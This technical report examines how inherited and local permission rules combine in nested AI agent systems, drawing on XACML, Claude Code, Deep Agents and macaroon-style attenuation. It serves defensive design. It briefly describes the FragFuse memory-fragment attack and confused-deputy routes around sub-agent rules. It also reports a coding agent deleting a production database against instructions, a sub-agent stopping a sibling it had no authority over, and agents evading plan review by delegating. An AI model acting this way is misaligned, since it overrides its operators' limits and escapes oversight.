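# Combining inherited safety rules with local rules in nested AI agent systems

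## Sub-agents, inherited rules and how they come to conflict

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop: it plans a step, carries it out using its software tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call the software that runs this loop the harness. The harness turns the model's output into actions, feeds the outcomes back to the model, and can pause at a checkpoint until a person approves.

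In many agent systems, an orchestrator agent now divides a task among sub-agents, which may start sub-agents of their own. These agents can access files, customer records and money, so people write safety rules for them. A company sets rules for all its agents, the team that built a workflow adds more, and so does whoever wrote a particular sub-agent. Sooner or later two of these rules conflict over the same action, and the software still has to resolve the conflict.

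This problem existed in computer security long before language models. The background chapter of *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (OASIS, 2017), an industry consortium's standard for writing access rules, describes a large enterprise where the information systems, legal, finance and human resources departments each manage part of the security policy. Agent systems differ in that another program may have started the agent making the request only a minute earlier, and the new agent starts with inherited rules.

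For simplicity, this report assumes that a single organisation governs every agent, which Reid and colleagues call "singular governance". When agents from different companies interact, nobody has authority over all of them, and much of what follows no longer works.

### From a task to a tree of agents

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a short text file usually defines a custom sub-agent. The top of the file gives a name, a description of the jobs the sub-agent suits and, optionally, a list of tools. The rest becomes its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude uses the descriptions to decide when to delegate, then writes the chosen sub-agent a message summarising the task. The sub-agent normally starts without the parent's conversation or the contents of files the parent has read, and it sends back a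 report when it finishes.

*Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a set of experiments with agents working on bank cases, spells out the separation between orchestrator and sub-agent in its prompts. Under these prompts, the orchestrator sees only the sub-agent's written report, "not what it saw or did". The sub-agent can use only the tools on a given list and must leave anything else to whoever assigned the work. The orchestrator therefore has the reason for the task, while the sub-agent has the details found during the work, and a safety rule may well depend on both.

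Agents become nested when a sub-agent delegates part of its own task. In Anthropic's example, a reviewer starts one verifier for each problem it finds. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation, and sub-agents in the third layer do not get the tool for starting more. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default depth of one for the company's coding agent, Codex, and warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated fan-out, which costs money and makes the system less predictable. Deeper nesting also means that more policies can apply to one action. An action at the third layer can fall under the policies of the organisation, the workflow and three successive sub-agents.

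### Who writes the rules

In Claude Code, administrators rank highest and can deploy settings and sub-agent definitions for a whole organisation, while each project has its own files and each developer has personal ones. If two sub-agent definitions share a name, Claude Code uses the one from the higher-ranking level. But it merges permission rules across levels, according to Anthropic, so the merged set can contain both a developer's permission and an administrator's prohibition.

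The workflow's author is the next source of rules. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an orchestration layer with a planning unit, which decides which tasks to do and in what order, and a policy unit, which sets constraints on how the agents do them. In its loan underwriting example, the planning unit assigns data extraction and credit scoring to different worker agents, and the policy unit's constraints apply to both.

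Rules also come from the person who wrote the sub-agent, who knows one job well but may never have seen the workflow that uses it. For example, one of Anthropic's sample sub-agents may run shell commands, but only to read from a database. Its file names a small script that runs before each command and blocks any that contains a word like DELETE or UPDATE. That rule applies only while that sub-agent is running. Sub-agents can also come in plugins, which strangers may have written. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores any such scripts and any permission mode in a plugin sub-agent's file.

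*ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules inside the operating system, lets a running agent add its own rules, for instance to narrow a sub-agent's scope. A checker in the kernel, the operating system's core, accepts a new rule only if it does not weaken any inherited rule.

### Requests, rules and the five possible answers

Most of the vocabulary here comes from XACML. A request describes one proposed action, who wants to take it, what it would act on, and the circumstances. A rule has an effect (permit or deny), a target that specifies which requests it covers, and often a condition. A policy is a set of rules together with a procedure for combining their results. For agents, it is convenient to call everything written at one level of the hierarchy a policy, so that the organisation, the workflow and the sub-agent each have one.

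The enforcement point is software that intercepts an action before it happens and sends the request to a decision point. The decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer, and the enforcement point then allows or blocks the action. Separating the two lets people change the rules without changing the application.

Evaluating a rule in XACML gives one of four results: permit (or allow), deny, not applicable or indeterminate. A rule is not applicable when the request falls outside it. For example, a rule that permits refunds up to $300 does not apply to a $400 refund. It does not forbid the larger refund, even if whoever wrote it thought of $300 as a cap. The result is indeterminate when the evaluation fails, perhaps because a needed fact is missing.

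Agent products add a fifth, "ask". Anthropic's Claude Code has allow, deny and ask rules, and an ask rule prompts for confirmation whenever the agent tries to use the tool it covers. This only works if someone is there to answer. When Codex runs unattended and an action needs new approval, the action fails and the parent workflow receives the error.

An enforcement point must either allow or block a request, so it has to convert "not applicable" and "indeterminate" into one or the other. OASIS leaves the behaviour of its basic enforcement point undefined for both results. It also defines a deny-biased version, which blocks everything except a clear permit, and a permit-biased version, which allows everything except a clear deny. The choice between these two versions sets the default decision, which applies in many cases that no rule-writer considered.

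### Rules that software enforces, and instructions to a model

Someone who wants to ban file deletion can configure the enforcement point to block it or write "never delete files" in the sub-agent's prompt. These two versions of the same rule give very different protection. In Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, not the model. Text in a prompt, or in the project instruction files that the model reads at the start, influences what Claude tries to do but does not change what Claude Code allows.

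Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the prompt-only approach "Pretty Please" policy enforcement. One example is a prompt for an orchestrator that routes work to research, writing and coding sub-agents. Its governance section includes an instruction never to share personal data, but nothing outside the model checks whether it obeys. Baracaldo also describes a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing, and blames the reliance on a soft instruction when access control was available.

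Baracaldo describes FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and mixes them with harmless text in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated the prompt-based access rules of four agents, as well as three purpose-built guard systems that depend on language models.

Code can't strictly enforce some policies. No program can decide with certainty whether an answer flatters the user too much, and Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement there as the best option. Enforced rules can also fail because of simple mistakes. For example, the database script above blocks nothing unless someone marks it as executable. But a single test can reveal that mistake, whereas no single test can show whether an instruction in a prompt will fail.

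A sub-agent can inherit all of its parent's enforced rules without receiving its written instructions. Claude Code's built-in sub-agents all inherit the permission rules of the parent conversation, but two of them, Explore and Plan, start without the project's instruction files. Anthropic advises users to restate any instructions these two need when delegating to them.

### Nine rules and six requests

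Suppose a company runs an orchestrator that handles billing complaints. It has started a sub-agent to issue refunds and tidy up the related accounts. Nine rules, all enforced by software, affect what the sub-agent does.

| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
| Organisation | O1: deny sending customer records outside the company |
| Organisation | O2: deny refunds above $500 |
| Workflow | W1: ask for refunds above $100 |
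| Workflow | W2: deny deleting files |
| Workflow | W3: allow reading every ledger |
| Sub-agent | S1: allow refunds up to $300 |
| Sub-agent | S2: allow deleting files in its own scratch folder |
| Sub-agent | S3: allow sending customer records to one analytics firm |
| Sub-agent | S4: deny reading the payroll ledger |

Each of these rules is reasonable on its own, but some are easier for software to apply than others. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) separates a permission policy, which specifies the agents that may use each tool and resource, from an information-flow policy, which limits what information may pass between agents. O1 and S3 resemble information-flow policies, except that they apply at the company's boundary rather than between agents. Software can easily block an upload of the customer database, but it is harder to detect an email that paraphrases three rows from it.

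Now the sub-agent makes six requests.

| Request | Rules that bear on it | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| A: refund $250 | W1 ask, S1 allow | Ask |
| B: delete a file in the scratch folder | W2 deny, S2 allow | Allow |
| C: send customer records to the analytics firm | O1 deny, S3 allow | Deny |
| D: read the payroll ledger | W3 allow, S4 deny | Deny |
| E: fetch exchange rates | None | Refuse until someone has looked |
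| F: issue a refund whose amount is missing | O2, W1 and S1, all unable to answer | Refuse until someone has looked |

The last column is a judgement about what a sensible company would want, and the reasons matter more than the verdicts. The sub-agent's author considered the $250 refund routine, but the workflow's author wanted a person to see it. A person can approve it in a minute, so the company keeps the check. The ban on deleting files exists to protect the business's documents, but the scratch folder holds only what the sub-agent put there, so the workflow's author would probably have made an exception if anyone had raised it. S3 may also rest on a decent reason, perhaps a contract with the firm, but the right to release customer records belongs to the company, not to the sub-agent's author. An agent that issues refunds does not need salary data from payroll.

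### Looser, stricter, silent, or short of a fact

In A, B and C, the sub-agent's policy is looser than its parent's and allows something that a higher level forbids or holds for approval. In D, the sub-agent's policy is stricter and gives up an ability that the workflow granted. This is usually safe, though a sub-agent that refuses too much can leave its task undone.

B, C and D each produce one allow and one deny, but the company wants the action in B to go ahead and the actions in C and D to stop. A procedure that uses only these answers must treat all three cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. B differs from C in who issued the prohibition and whether that person would accept an exception, and the answers include neither fact. The system has to get that information from the rule's level, its place in an order, or an explicit mark that an exception is acceptable.

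No rule covers E. Exchange rates are public and fetching them is probably harmless, but a request to an outside server can also carry data out, and nobody with authority has considered it. Refusing and telling someone causes a delay the first time, but somebody can then write a rule.

F is different because three rules concern refunds and none can be evaluated without the amount. A $40 refund is allowed, but the organisation forbids a $4,000 one. In XACML, a missing fact makes a rule indeterminate only if the rule's author has marked that fact as required, and by default it is not. Without that marking, a target that tests the amount fails to match, so O2, W1 and S1 would all return "not applicable" and F would look exactly like E. A permit-biased enforcement point would then allow the refund. A deny-biased one would still stop it, but the log would record the wrong reason.

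Real deployments also have conflicts that these six requests don't cover. Baracaldo describes an agent with one policy against sending email and another that requires emailing an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm. The agent can't satisfy both in that situation, and Baracaldo lists how to resolve such conflicts as an open issue. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) raises a less obvious problem for systems in which each policy returns a probability of violation. Many low scores for the same action can combine to block it, even if no single policy would have.

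### Three ways to reach one decision

A combining algorithm is the procedure that turns several answers into one. Three of them do most of the work in access-control standards such as XACML:

- Deny-overrides: one matching denial decides, whatever else matches.
- Permit-overrides: one matching permission decides, whatever else matches.
- First-applicable: the first matching rule in a fixed order decides.

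OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that extends XACML's model to formats other than XML, keeps all three. The draft of OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) redefines XACML as the XML form of ACAL. Neither XACML 3.0 nor ACAL can return "ask", so designers of agent systems must decide for themselves where it ranks. Claude Code ranks it between deny and allow.

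A system can use different algorithms to combine different sets of rules. *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) gives the example of a hospital with one policy for patient records and another for medical records. Any denial within a policy makes that policy refuse access, but the hospital grants access if either policy permits it. Designers of a nested agent system can also choose an algorithm at each level, so they could treat the organisation's prohibition on releasing customer records differently from the workflow's prohibition on deleting files.

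## Deciding what passes from a parent agent to its sub-agents

A combining algorithm can only combine the rules it receives. If the organisation's ban on releasing customer records never applies to the refund sub-agent, it does not matter whether denials override permissions, because no rule contradicts S3. The designer must therefore first decide what a new sub-agent receives from its parent. Current products handle this in four ways, and some mix them. The sub-agent may inherit every rule, replace the inherited rules with its own, follow a policy that does not depend on the parent, or adopt the parent's general mode of working.

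### Inheriting every rule

In the first design, all the parent's rules bind the sub-agent, and the sub-agent's author may only add more. Claude Code treats the prohibitions in its settings files this way. In Anthropic's example, a rule that blocks `git push`, the command that publishes code changes, applies to both the main conversation and the sub-agents. Any scripts in the settings files that check actions before they run also apply to both. The author of a prohibition can therefore rely on it even in sub-agents whose authors have never read it.

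The obvious drawback appears in request B. W2 forbids deleting files and the sub-agent's author can't lift that rule, so the scratch folder fills up until the workflow's author writes an exception.

A less obvious problem is that the sub-agent also inherits permissions. The refund sub-agent gets W3, the right to read every ledger, because its parent had it. Only S4 keeps it out of payroll, and the author could forget to include S4. Reid and colleagues recommend giving downstream agents narrow, task-specific permissions instead of broad authority from upstream. A sensible version of full inheritance passes down every prohibition and approval requirement, but only the permissions the task needs.

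Under a "may only add" restriction, new rules can still loosen the inherited policy, because they can be allow rules, as S1, S2 and S3 are. Whether these three do depends on the combining algorithm, or on a check like ActPlane's that rejects any rule that would weaken an inherited one.

### Replacing the parent's rules

Deep Agents, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, has rules about which files an agent may read or write. A sub-agent without a permissions field inherits its parent's list. If an author fills in the field, LangChain explains, the new list replaces the parent's entirely, and an empty list removes all restrictions instead of keeping the parent's.

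Replacement lets the author see the complete file policy in one place, and an exception like S2 works immediately. But the author has to copy every parent limit worth keeping. In LangChain's *Permissions*, the guide for Python users, the parent may read and write only inside a workspace folder, and an "auditor" sub-agent should be read-only. The auditor's list bans all writing, allows reading the workspace, and then bans reading anything else. The last rule repeats one of the parent's limits. Without it, the auditor could read every file, because Deep Agents allows any call that no rule matches. If somebody later tightens the parent's list, the auditor's list won't change.

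An example in LangChain's *SubAgent* probably grants more access than intended. The parent is not allowed to access a "restricted" folder, and a "reader" sub-agent has a single rule that allows reading it. That rule replaces all of the parent's rules, and Deep Agents allows any call that no rule matches, so the reader's rule has the same effect as an empty list. With the built-in file tools, the reader can also write to every folder, including the restricted one.

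Deep Agents applies these rules only to its built-in file tools, not to custom tools or shell commands, so they wouldn't govern refunds. But if the company handled all nine of its rules the same way, only S1 to S4 would be left. The $250 refund would go through without approval, and the customer records would go to the analytics firm. A $4,000 refund would also go through, since no remaining rule applies to it and the default is to allow.

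### Giving the sub-agent a policy of its own

A sub-agent can also have a fixed policy that applies whichever agent starts it. Unlike replacement, this design never falls back on the parent's rules when the policy's author leaves something out. A reviewer can check the policy once and know what the sub-agent may do in every workflow, and a parent's mistake can't loosen it.

A sub-agent with more access than its parent can be misused. For example, an orchestrator that can't read the payroll ledger can start a sub-agent that can, then ask it for a summary. Security researchers call such a sub-agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone else steers into misusing that authority. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that every delegation to a sub-agent adds another deputy. Claude Code deliberately lets the file that defines a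 sub-agent connect it to tool servers that the main conversation can't reach, although an administrator's restrictions on servers still apply.

A layer of common rules above the individual policies removes much of the danger. Docker's agent software lets an author set permissions in one agent's configuration and lets a user set others for every agent they run. If O1 and O2 were in such a common layer and denials took precedence, the company would get the result it wants for B, C and D. But it would still lose W1, which belongs to the workflow, so nobody would review the $250 refund. Moving W1 into Docker's common layer might not help, because Docker treats ask rules in configuration files as advice from the author, and a mode chosen by the user can override them.

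### Inheriting a mode

A mode sets how freely an agent may act. Claude Code applies it after checking the deny and ask rules, so the mode governs actions that those rules leave open. In `default` mode, Claude Code prompts for permission. In `dontAsk`, it denies anything that would have needed a prompt. In `plan`, the agent explores and drafts a plan without editing source files. In `acceptEdits`, Claude Code approves file edits in the working folder. In `auto`, a classifier model decides whether to allow an action. In `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code approves almost everything.

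A sub-agent's file can name a mode, but the main conversation's mode determines whether Claude Code uses it. Anthropic describes these combinations:

| Main conversation's mode | Effect of the mode in the sub-agent's file |
|---|---|
| `plan` | Almost none: the sub-agent stays in `plan` |
| `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions` | None: the sub-agent runs in the main conversation's mode |
| `default` or `dontAsk` | The sub-agent uses its own mode, but never `bypassPermissions`, and `auto` only where available |

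Inheriting `plan` protects the user because, as Anthropic explains, a main agent could otherwise avoid review of its plan by handing the work to a sub-agent. An older version of Anthropic's documentation listed only the three looser modes as inherited, so anyone who relies on this protection should check the documentation for their version.

Inheriting `bypassPermissions` spreads risk in the same way. If the main conversation is in this mode, Claude Code ignores a sub-agent's own mode setting, even if it is `plan`. Anthropic warns that sub-agents may have different prompts and less constrained behavior than the main agent, and that inheriting this mode gives them "full, autonomous system access". Deny and ask rules still hold, including O1, W1 and W2. But Claude Code would approve request E, which no rule covers.

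In the bottom row of the table, a sub-agent can be less strict than its parent. Suppose an unattended agent runs in `dontAsk`, which denies any file edit that would need approval. It can start a sub-agent whose own mode is `acceptEdits`, and that sub-agent can make the edit. Giving the sub-agent the stricter of the two modes would prevent this and also respect the cautious author in the previous paragraph, at least where one mode is clearly stricter than the other.

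Permissions can also pass from a sub-agent to its parent. When a background sub-agent in Claude Code needs approval, the prompt appears in the main session. If the user gives an answer that lasts for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the main conversation as well, so a user who meant to give permission only to the sub-agent has also given it to the parent.

### Tools, credentials and controls that are not rules

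A sub-agent's rules show only part of what it can do. Its tools determine which actions it can attempt, and its credentials determine which of its requests outside services will accept.

Products often treat tools, approval requirements and middleware separately from permissions. In Claude Code, a sub-agent inherits the available tools unless its file lists others, but one that runs in the background gets a smaller built-in set, so the same file can produce different tools in different runs. In Deep Agents, a sub-agent's own tool list replaces the inherited one, just as its own permissions do. Human approval requirements pass down unless the sub-agent overrides them. According to LangChain, custom middleware, which is code that developers insert around an agent's calls for jobs such as logging and rate limiting, does not pass down by default. If a company had written its refund limit as middleware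 on the orchestrator, then even with no rule changed, the limit would not cover work delegated to a sub-agent.

Credentials need the most care, because an outside service checks the credential and has no information about the agent's other rules. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found that the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen did not, by default, narrow authority when one agent delegated to another. The paper also reports a simulation of 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when agents shared one credential, but only 1.5 on average when each delegation used a new, narrower credential.

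The size of that contrast means little because, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge, a larger simulated environment would have increased it. They also work for a company that sells this kind of protection. But their main point doesn't depend on the numbers. A narrow credential exposes only what the sub-agent's task requires, rather than everything a shared credential opens. Checking the narrow credential took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is not a good reason to share credentials.

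### Memory and the power to stop other agents

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, built a formal model of what passes down when one agent starts another. Their agents form a tree with a main agent at the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent has a role, a memory and a set of capabilities, such as starting or stopping other agents. The role determines which tools and services it may use. Each sub-agent has one of three memory modes:

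- Inherit-full: it receives everything in the parent's memory.
- Inherit-partial: it receives a selection made by the parent.
- Agent-agnostic: it receives nothing from the parent's memory.

Cai and colleagues then state three invariants, conditions that a correct system must always satisfy. Only an agent's direct parent or the main agent may stop it. A sub-agent's memory may contain only what its memory mode permits. A sub-agent *b* may use only the resources its role permits, written as Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)), where ρ(*b*) is the sub-agent's role and τ gives the resources permitted for that role.

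They found four classes of failure, mainly in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent:

- Unrestricted memory inheritance. OpenClaw copied the parent's whole context into some sub-agents. One that existed only to tell jokes about history still obeyed a keyword instruction that its parent had received earlier. A malicious instruction could spread from the main agent to its descendants in the same way.
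- Missing access control. Sub-agents received nearly all tools, including the ability to run shell commands, whatever their role.
- Diverging memory. A sub-agent works from a snapshot, so it doesn't learn that its parent has since corrected or withdrawn an instruction.
- Unauthorised termination. A sub-agent that reported Bitcoin prices stopped a sibling when a user told it to, although it had no authority over that sibling.

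The failures recurred with models from five other vendors, which supports Cai and colleagues' view that the framework caused them. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, did better on memory because they start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role. They also lack the long-running sub-agents that made the termination failure possible. But Cai and colleagues attribute this to missing features, not to deliberate access control. Both frameworks still had problems with stale memory and missing limits on tools.

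The main proposed defence is a registry that would record each sub-agent's tools and capabilities when it starts. An enforcement point would check every call against the registry, and a parent couldn't grant anything it doesn't hold itself. If an agent tried to stop another that is not its child, the request would go to their shared parent. For memory, the proposal is to label each segment by sensitivity and copy only the segments that suit the sub-agent's role. A shared log would record later changes, and a sub-agent would check it before acting on inherited memory.

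Cai and colleagues explain how these defences would have stopped each attack, but report no measurements of them in use. The memory labels work only if someone assigns them correctly. The log works reliably only if the framework performs the check, since a model may ignore a warning that its information is stale. The registry fixes a sub-agent's permissions for its lifetime, so an attacker can't persuade the system to expand them. However, an administrator who wants to withdraw a permission from a running sub-agent apparently has to stop the sub-agent.

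Passing down less memory isn't always safer. The agent-agnostic mode keeps out malicious instructions, but it also keeps out every warning in the parent's conversation. *MasDrift* (2026) notes that a delegated goal and its authorisation boundary "are not the same object", and that a sub-agent can receive the goal without the boundary. If the user told the orchestrator not to refund one disputed invoice, a sub-agent with an empty memory won't know that unless the orchestrator repeats the instruction or, better, turns it into an enforced rule.

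Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, with no one monitoring or controlling them, after someone terminates their supervisor. A stop signal should therefore pass automatically from a parent agent to all the agents below it.

### Attenuation: authority that can only shrink

The invariant on resources mentions a sub-agent's role but not its parent, so on its own it would let an orchestrator with little authority start a sub-agent with a powerful role. The registry's ban on granting a sub-agent anything its parent lacks prevents this. The ban applies the principle of attenuation, under which authority may shrink but never grow as it passes from one holder to another.

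The idea comes from capability systems of the 1960s, in which a program holds its authority as an unforgeable object that it can pass on. Wei and Xiong note that passing on such an object is easy, but first narrowing the authority it grants is hard. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) gave a practical solution for web services. A macaroon is a credential that any holder can restrict further by adding conditions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

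It relies on a keyed digest, or HMAC, a short code that only someone with the right key can compute from a message. The service starts with a secret root key and computes

signature₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier).

A holder who wants to pass on a narrower credential adds a caveat and computes

signature₁ = HMAC(signature₀, caveat).

The recipient gets the identifier, the caveat and signature₁, but not signature₀. It can add another caveat by using signature₁ as the next key, but it can't remove the first caveat because that would require signature₀. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the whole chain from its root key and checks that every caveat holds.

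Suppose the orchestrator gives the refund sub-agent a macaroon with the caveat "amount at most $300". If an attacker gets the sub-agent to add "amount at most $1,000", the limit stays at $300 because both caveats must hold. A caveat can also require proof from another service. The company could therefore issue one credential for refunds up to $100 and a second for refunds up to $300 that works only with fresh proof of a person's approval.

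Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it, unless a caveat ties it to a particular holder. In the basic design, only the target service can verify a macaroon. Withdrawing one early is difficult, so Birgisson and colleagues suggest lifetimes as short as a few seconds.

*AIP* (2026) explains that in OAuth, the most common system for granting access to web services, only the authorisation server can narrow a token. An agent therefore has to go back to the server for each delegation, which is slower but lets an administrator control delegation from one place. *CAPMAS* (2026) avoids this step by building agent delegation on macaroons, which are tokens that an agent can narrow itself. *AIP* considers macaroons adequate for simple narrowing inside one trust domain, which roughly matches a company that governs all its own agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes similar tokens for agents,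 such as one that gives read-only access to a single project folder.

Other designs define "narrower" for an agent. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a parent can create a grant for a sub-agent only if the grant's purpose falls within the parent's. The grant's data labels, operations and permitted destinations must be subsets of the parent's, and its remaining delegation depth must be smaller. A parent with no depth left can't delegate. If an orchestrator tries to grant an outside destination it doesn't hold, the system rejects the grant before the sub-agent's model has proposed anything. Here, the company would discover S3 when the orchestrator started the refund sub-agent, rather than when the records were about to leave.

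*AGENTCAP* (2026) treats a request for wider authority as malformed rather than simply denying it. It also checks every link in the delegation chain each time, including whether someone has revoked it, so a sub-agent can't keep using authority its parent has lost.

Attenuation works only if software can determine which of two grants is narrower, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this ordering depends on the domain. A $300 limit is narrower than a $500 one, but neither "refunds up to $300 for anyone" nor "refunds of any size for customers of ten years or more" contains the other. When a system can't rank two grants, it should refuse the delegation or ask a person.

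Narrowing each agent's permissions also does not limit what several agents do together. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents allowed one purchase each can make two purchases between them. A single agent can also combine permitted actions into a forbidden result, such as by reading a customer file and then sending an ordinary email. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) addresses this by passing budgets down the chain and checking each request against earlier actions. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, the checks reduced utility by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings.

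Strict attenuation also makes S2 impossible, because the workflow has no right to delete files and so can't pass one on. As with full inheritance, only the workflow's author can make the exception, by narrowing W2 so that it doesn't cover scratch folders.

### Listing what each sub-agent receives

Before choosing a combining algorithm, someone should write an inventory for each sub-agent. The following steps use the refund sub-agent as the example.

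1. Write down what the task needs. The refund sub-agent needs the refund tool, the billing ledger and its scratch folder.
2. List every rule that reaches it, with the level that each came from. For each setting in the sub-agent's file, check the current documentation to see whether it adds to the parent's value, replaces it or has no effect. Do the same when the file leaves the setting out.
3. List its tools, including any that the parent lacks. Note which of the parent's scripts and middleware still run around them.
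4. List its credentials, and what each would let a thief do with no other rule in force. If the refund credential has no limit of its own, O2 protects the company only while every refund passes through the enforcement point.
5. List what it receives from the parent's memory and instructions, and whether a later correction would reach it.
6. List the agents it can start, message or stop, and check what happens to it when its parent stops.
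7. Compare the inventory with the first step. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) uses the term "delegated-scope violation" for an agent changing something that its permissions allow but its assignment doesn't cover. Each permission that the task doesn't need makes such a violation possible, so remove it. If the sub-agent can do anything that its parent can't, a named person should either approve that explicitly or take it away.

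## Deny-overrides: letting any prohibition decide

Once someone has listed the rules that apply to a sub-agent, the system still has to combine their results into one decision. Under deny-overrides, it denies the action if any matching rule prohibits it, regardless of who wrote that rule or how many narrower rules allow the action.

### The algorithm step by step

When the software can evaluate every rule, deny-overrides gives one of three results. If any rule denies the request, the result is deny. If none denies it and at least one allows it, the result is allow. If no rule matches, the result is "not applicable".

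Rules that fail to evaluate need more care. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013) keeps track of what each failed rule could have answered. O2 can only deny, so its failure counts as Indeterminate{D}. S1 can only permit, so its failure counts as Indeterminate{P}. A policy that could have gone either way gives Indeterminate{DP}. The algorithm then takes the first of these steps that fits:

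1. If any answer is deny, the result is deny.
2. If any answer is Indeterminate{DP}, so is the result.
3. If one answer is Indeterminate{D} and another is permit or Indeterminate{P}, the result is Indeterminate{DP}.
4. If any answer is Indeterminate{D}, so is the result.
5. If any answer is permit, the result is permit.
6. If any answer is Indeterminate{P}, so is the result.
7. Otherwise the result is not applicable.

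The steps are ordered so that a failed prohibition stops any permission from deciding the result, because the prohibition might have applied. A failed permission doesn't change the result if another rule permits the action. The letters in braces are used only internally, and the enforcement point receives a plain "indeterminate".

Products and manuals don't all follow these steps. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, an access-control vendor's guide, drops the letters from indeterminate answers and ranks them all above permit. Read literally, it gives "indeterminate" when one permission can't be evaluated and another applies, where the standard gives permit. XACML 3.0 also keeps an older version of deny-overrides for compatibility, which turns an indeterminate policy into a denial. Two systems sold as deny-overrides may therefore treat a missing fact differently, and request F is a good way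 to check whether they do.

### The six requests

The table ranks "ask" between deny and allow, and assumes that the refund rules mark the amount as a required fact.

| Request | Answers | Result | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund $250 | W1 ask, S1 allow | Ask | Ask |
| B: delete a file in the scratch folder | W2 deny, S2 allow | Deny | Allow |
| C: send customer records to the analytics firm | O1 deny, S3 allow | Deny | Deny |
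| D: read the payroll ledger | W3 allow, S4 deny | Deny | Deny |
| E: fetch exchange rates | None | Not applicable, left to the default | Refuse until someone has looked |
| F: issue a refund whose amount is missing | O2, W1 and S1 all fail | Indeterminate | Refuse until someone has looked |

Deny-overrides gets A, C and D right and B wrong. In F, O2 and S1 together trigger step 3. The enforcement point then decides how to handle E and F, and a deny-biased one will refuse both.

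### Why the order of evaluation doesn't matter

Suppose every rule can be evaluated, and give each answer a rank: 0 for not applicable, 1 for allow, 2 for ask and 3 for deny. The combined result is then

result = max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ),

where *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the ranks of the individual answers. The largest number in a list stays the same however someone shuffles the list. Grouping makes no difference either. The system can combine the sub-agent's rules first and add the workflow's and the organisation's later, or throw all nine into one pile.

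Ramli and colleagues extend this idea to failed rules. They place XACML's six possible answers in a partial order, with not applicable at the bottom and deny at the top, and define deny-overrides as the least upper bound of the answers given, meaning the lowest answer that is at least as high as all of them. Neither Permit nor Indeterminate{D} ranks above the other, and the lowest answer above both is Indeterminate{DP}, which step 3 returns. A least upper bound depends only on which answers are present, so the order in which rules are evaluated still doesn't matter. But a system that stops at the first error loses this guarantee, because it would return an error or a denial depending on which rule it reached first.

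Evaluation order can also affect which obligations accompany a decision. An XACML rule can include an obligation, which is an instruction that the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision, such as notifying the security team. OASIS lets the decision point stop at the first denial, and rules it never evaluates contribute no obligations. If two rules forbid an upload and only one includes an obligation to notify the security team, the team may hear about some attempts and not others. A variant called ordered-deny-overrides evaluates the rules in their listed order, which at least makes the behaviour repeatable.

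### Deny-unless-permit

XACML's deny-unless-permit variant gives permissions priority over denials, although its name sounds strict. It returns permit if any answer is permit, and deny in every other case. Applied directly to the nine rules, it would refuse only E and F, and would let the sub-agent delete its scratch files, send customer records to the analytics firm and read the payroll ledger.

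Its counterpart, permit-unless-deny, denies an action if any rule denies it and allows everything else. It would allow E, where no rule exists, and F, where O2 could not function.

Deny-unless-permit is useful as an outer layer, and OASIS recommends it for the top of a policy structure. The system first combines all the rules by deny-overrides, then passes the result through deny-unless-permit. A permit remains a permit, while "not applicable" and "indeterminate" become denials. The outer layer must have only this one input, because a permit from a second policy would override the denial inside. An agent system also has to let "ask" through unchanged, or the $250 refund will fail before anyone can approve it. The log should keep the inner result, because an engineer can't tell from "deny" alone whether a rule forbade the action or a fact was missing.

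### What a parent and a child can rely on

The main argument for deny-overrides is that a parent's prohibition survives anything a child adds. Let *A*ᵢ be the set of requests that level *i* allows and *D*ᵢ the set it denies. Leaving aside approvals and failures, the sub-agent may do

(*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ) \ (*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ),

which means everything that some level allows, minus everything that any level denies. Another level can add to the set of denials but can't take anything out. O1 therefore keeps customer records inside the company whatever S3 allows, and it will do the same for a sub-agent that nobody has written yet. Whoever is responsible for O1 needs to check that it reaches every agent and recognises every upload, but doesn't need to read the other rules.

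Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, studies guarantees of this kind, which follow from a policy's structure regardless of later decisions and extensions. Gheorghiu points out that existing verification methods need a complete policy before they can start. Such methods are poorly suited to a tree of agents, where a new sub-agent may bring new rules at any moment. Under deny-overrides, a request that matches a prohibition stays denied whatever rules are added later, which is about the simplest guarantee that doesn't depend on having the whole policy.

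A child can also tighten the policy, as S4 does, and S4's author didn't need the workflow team's consent.

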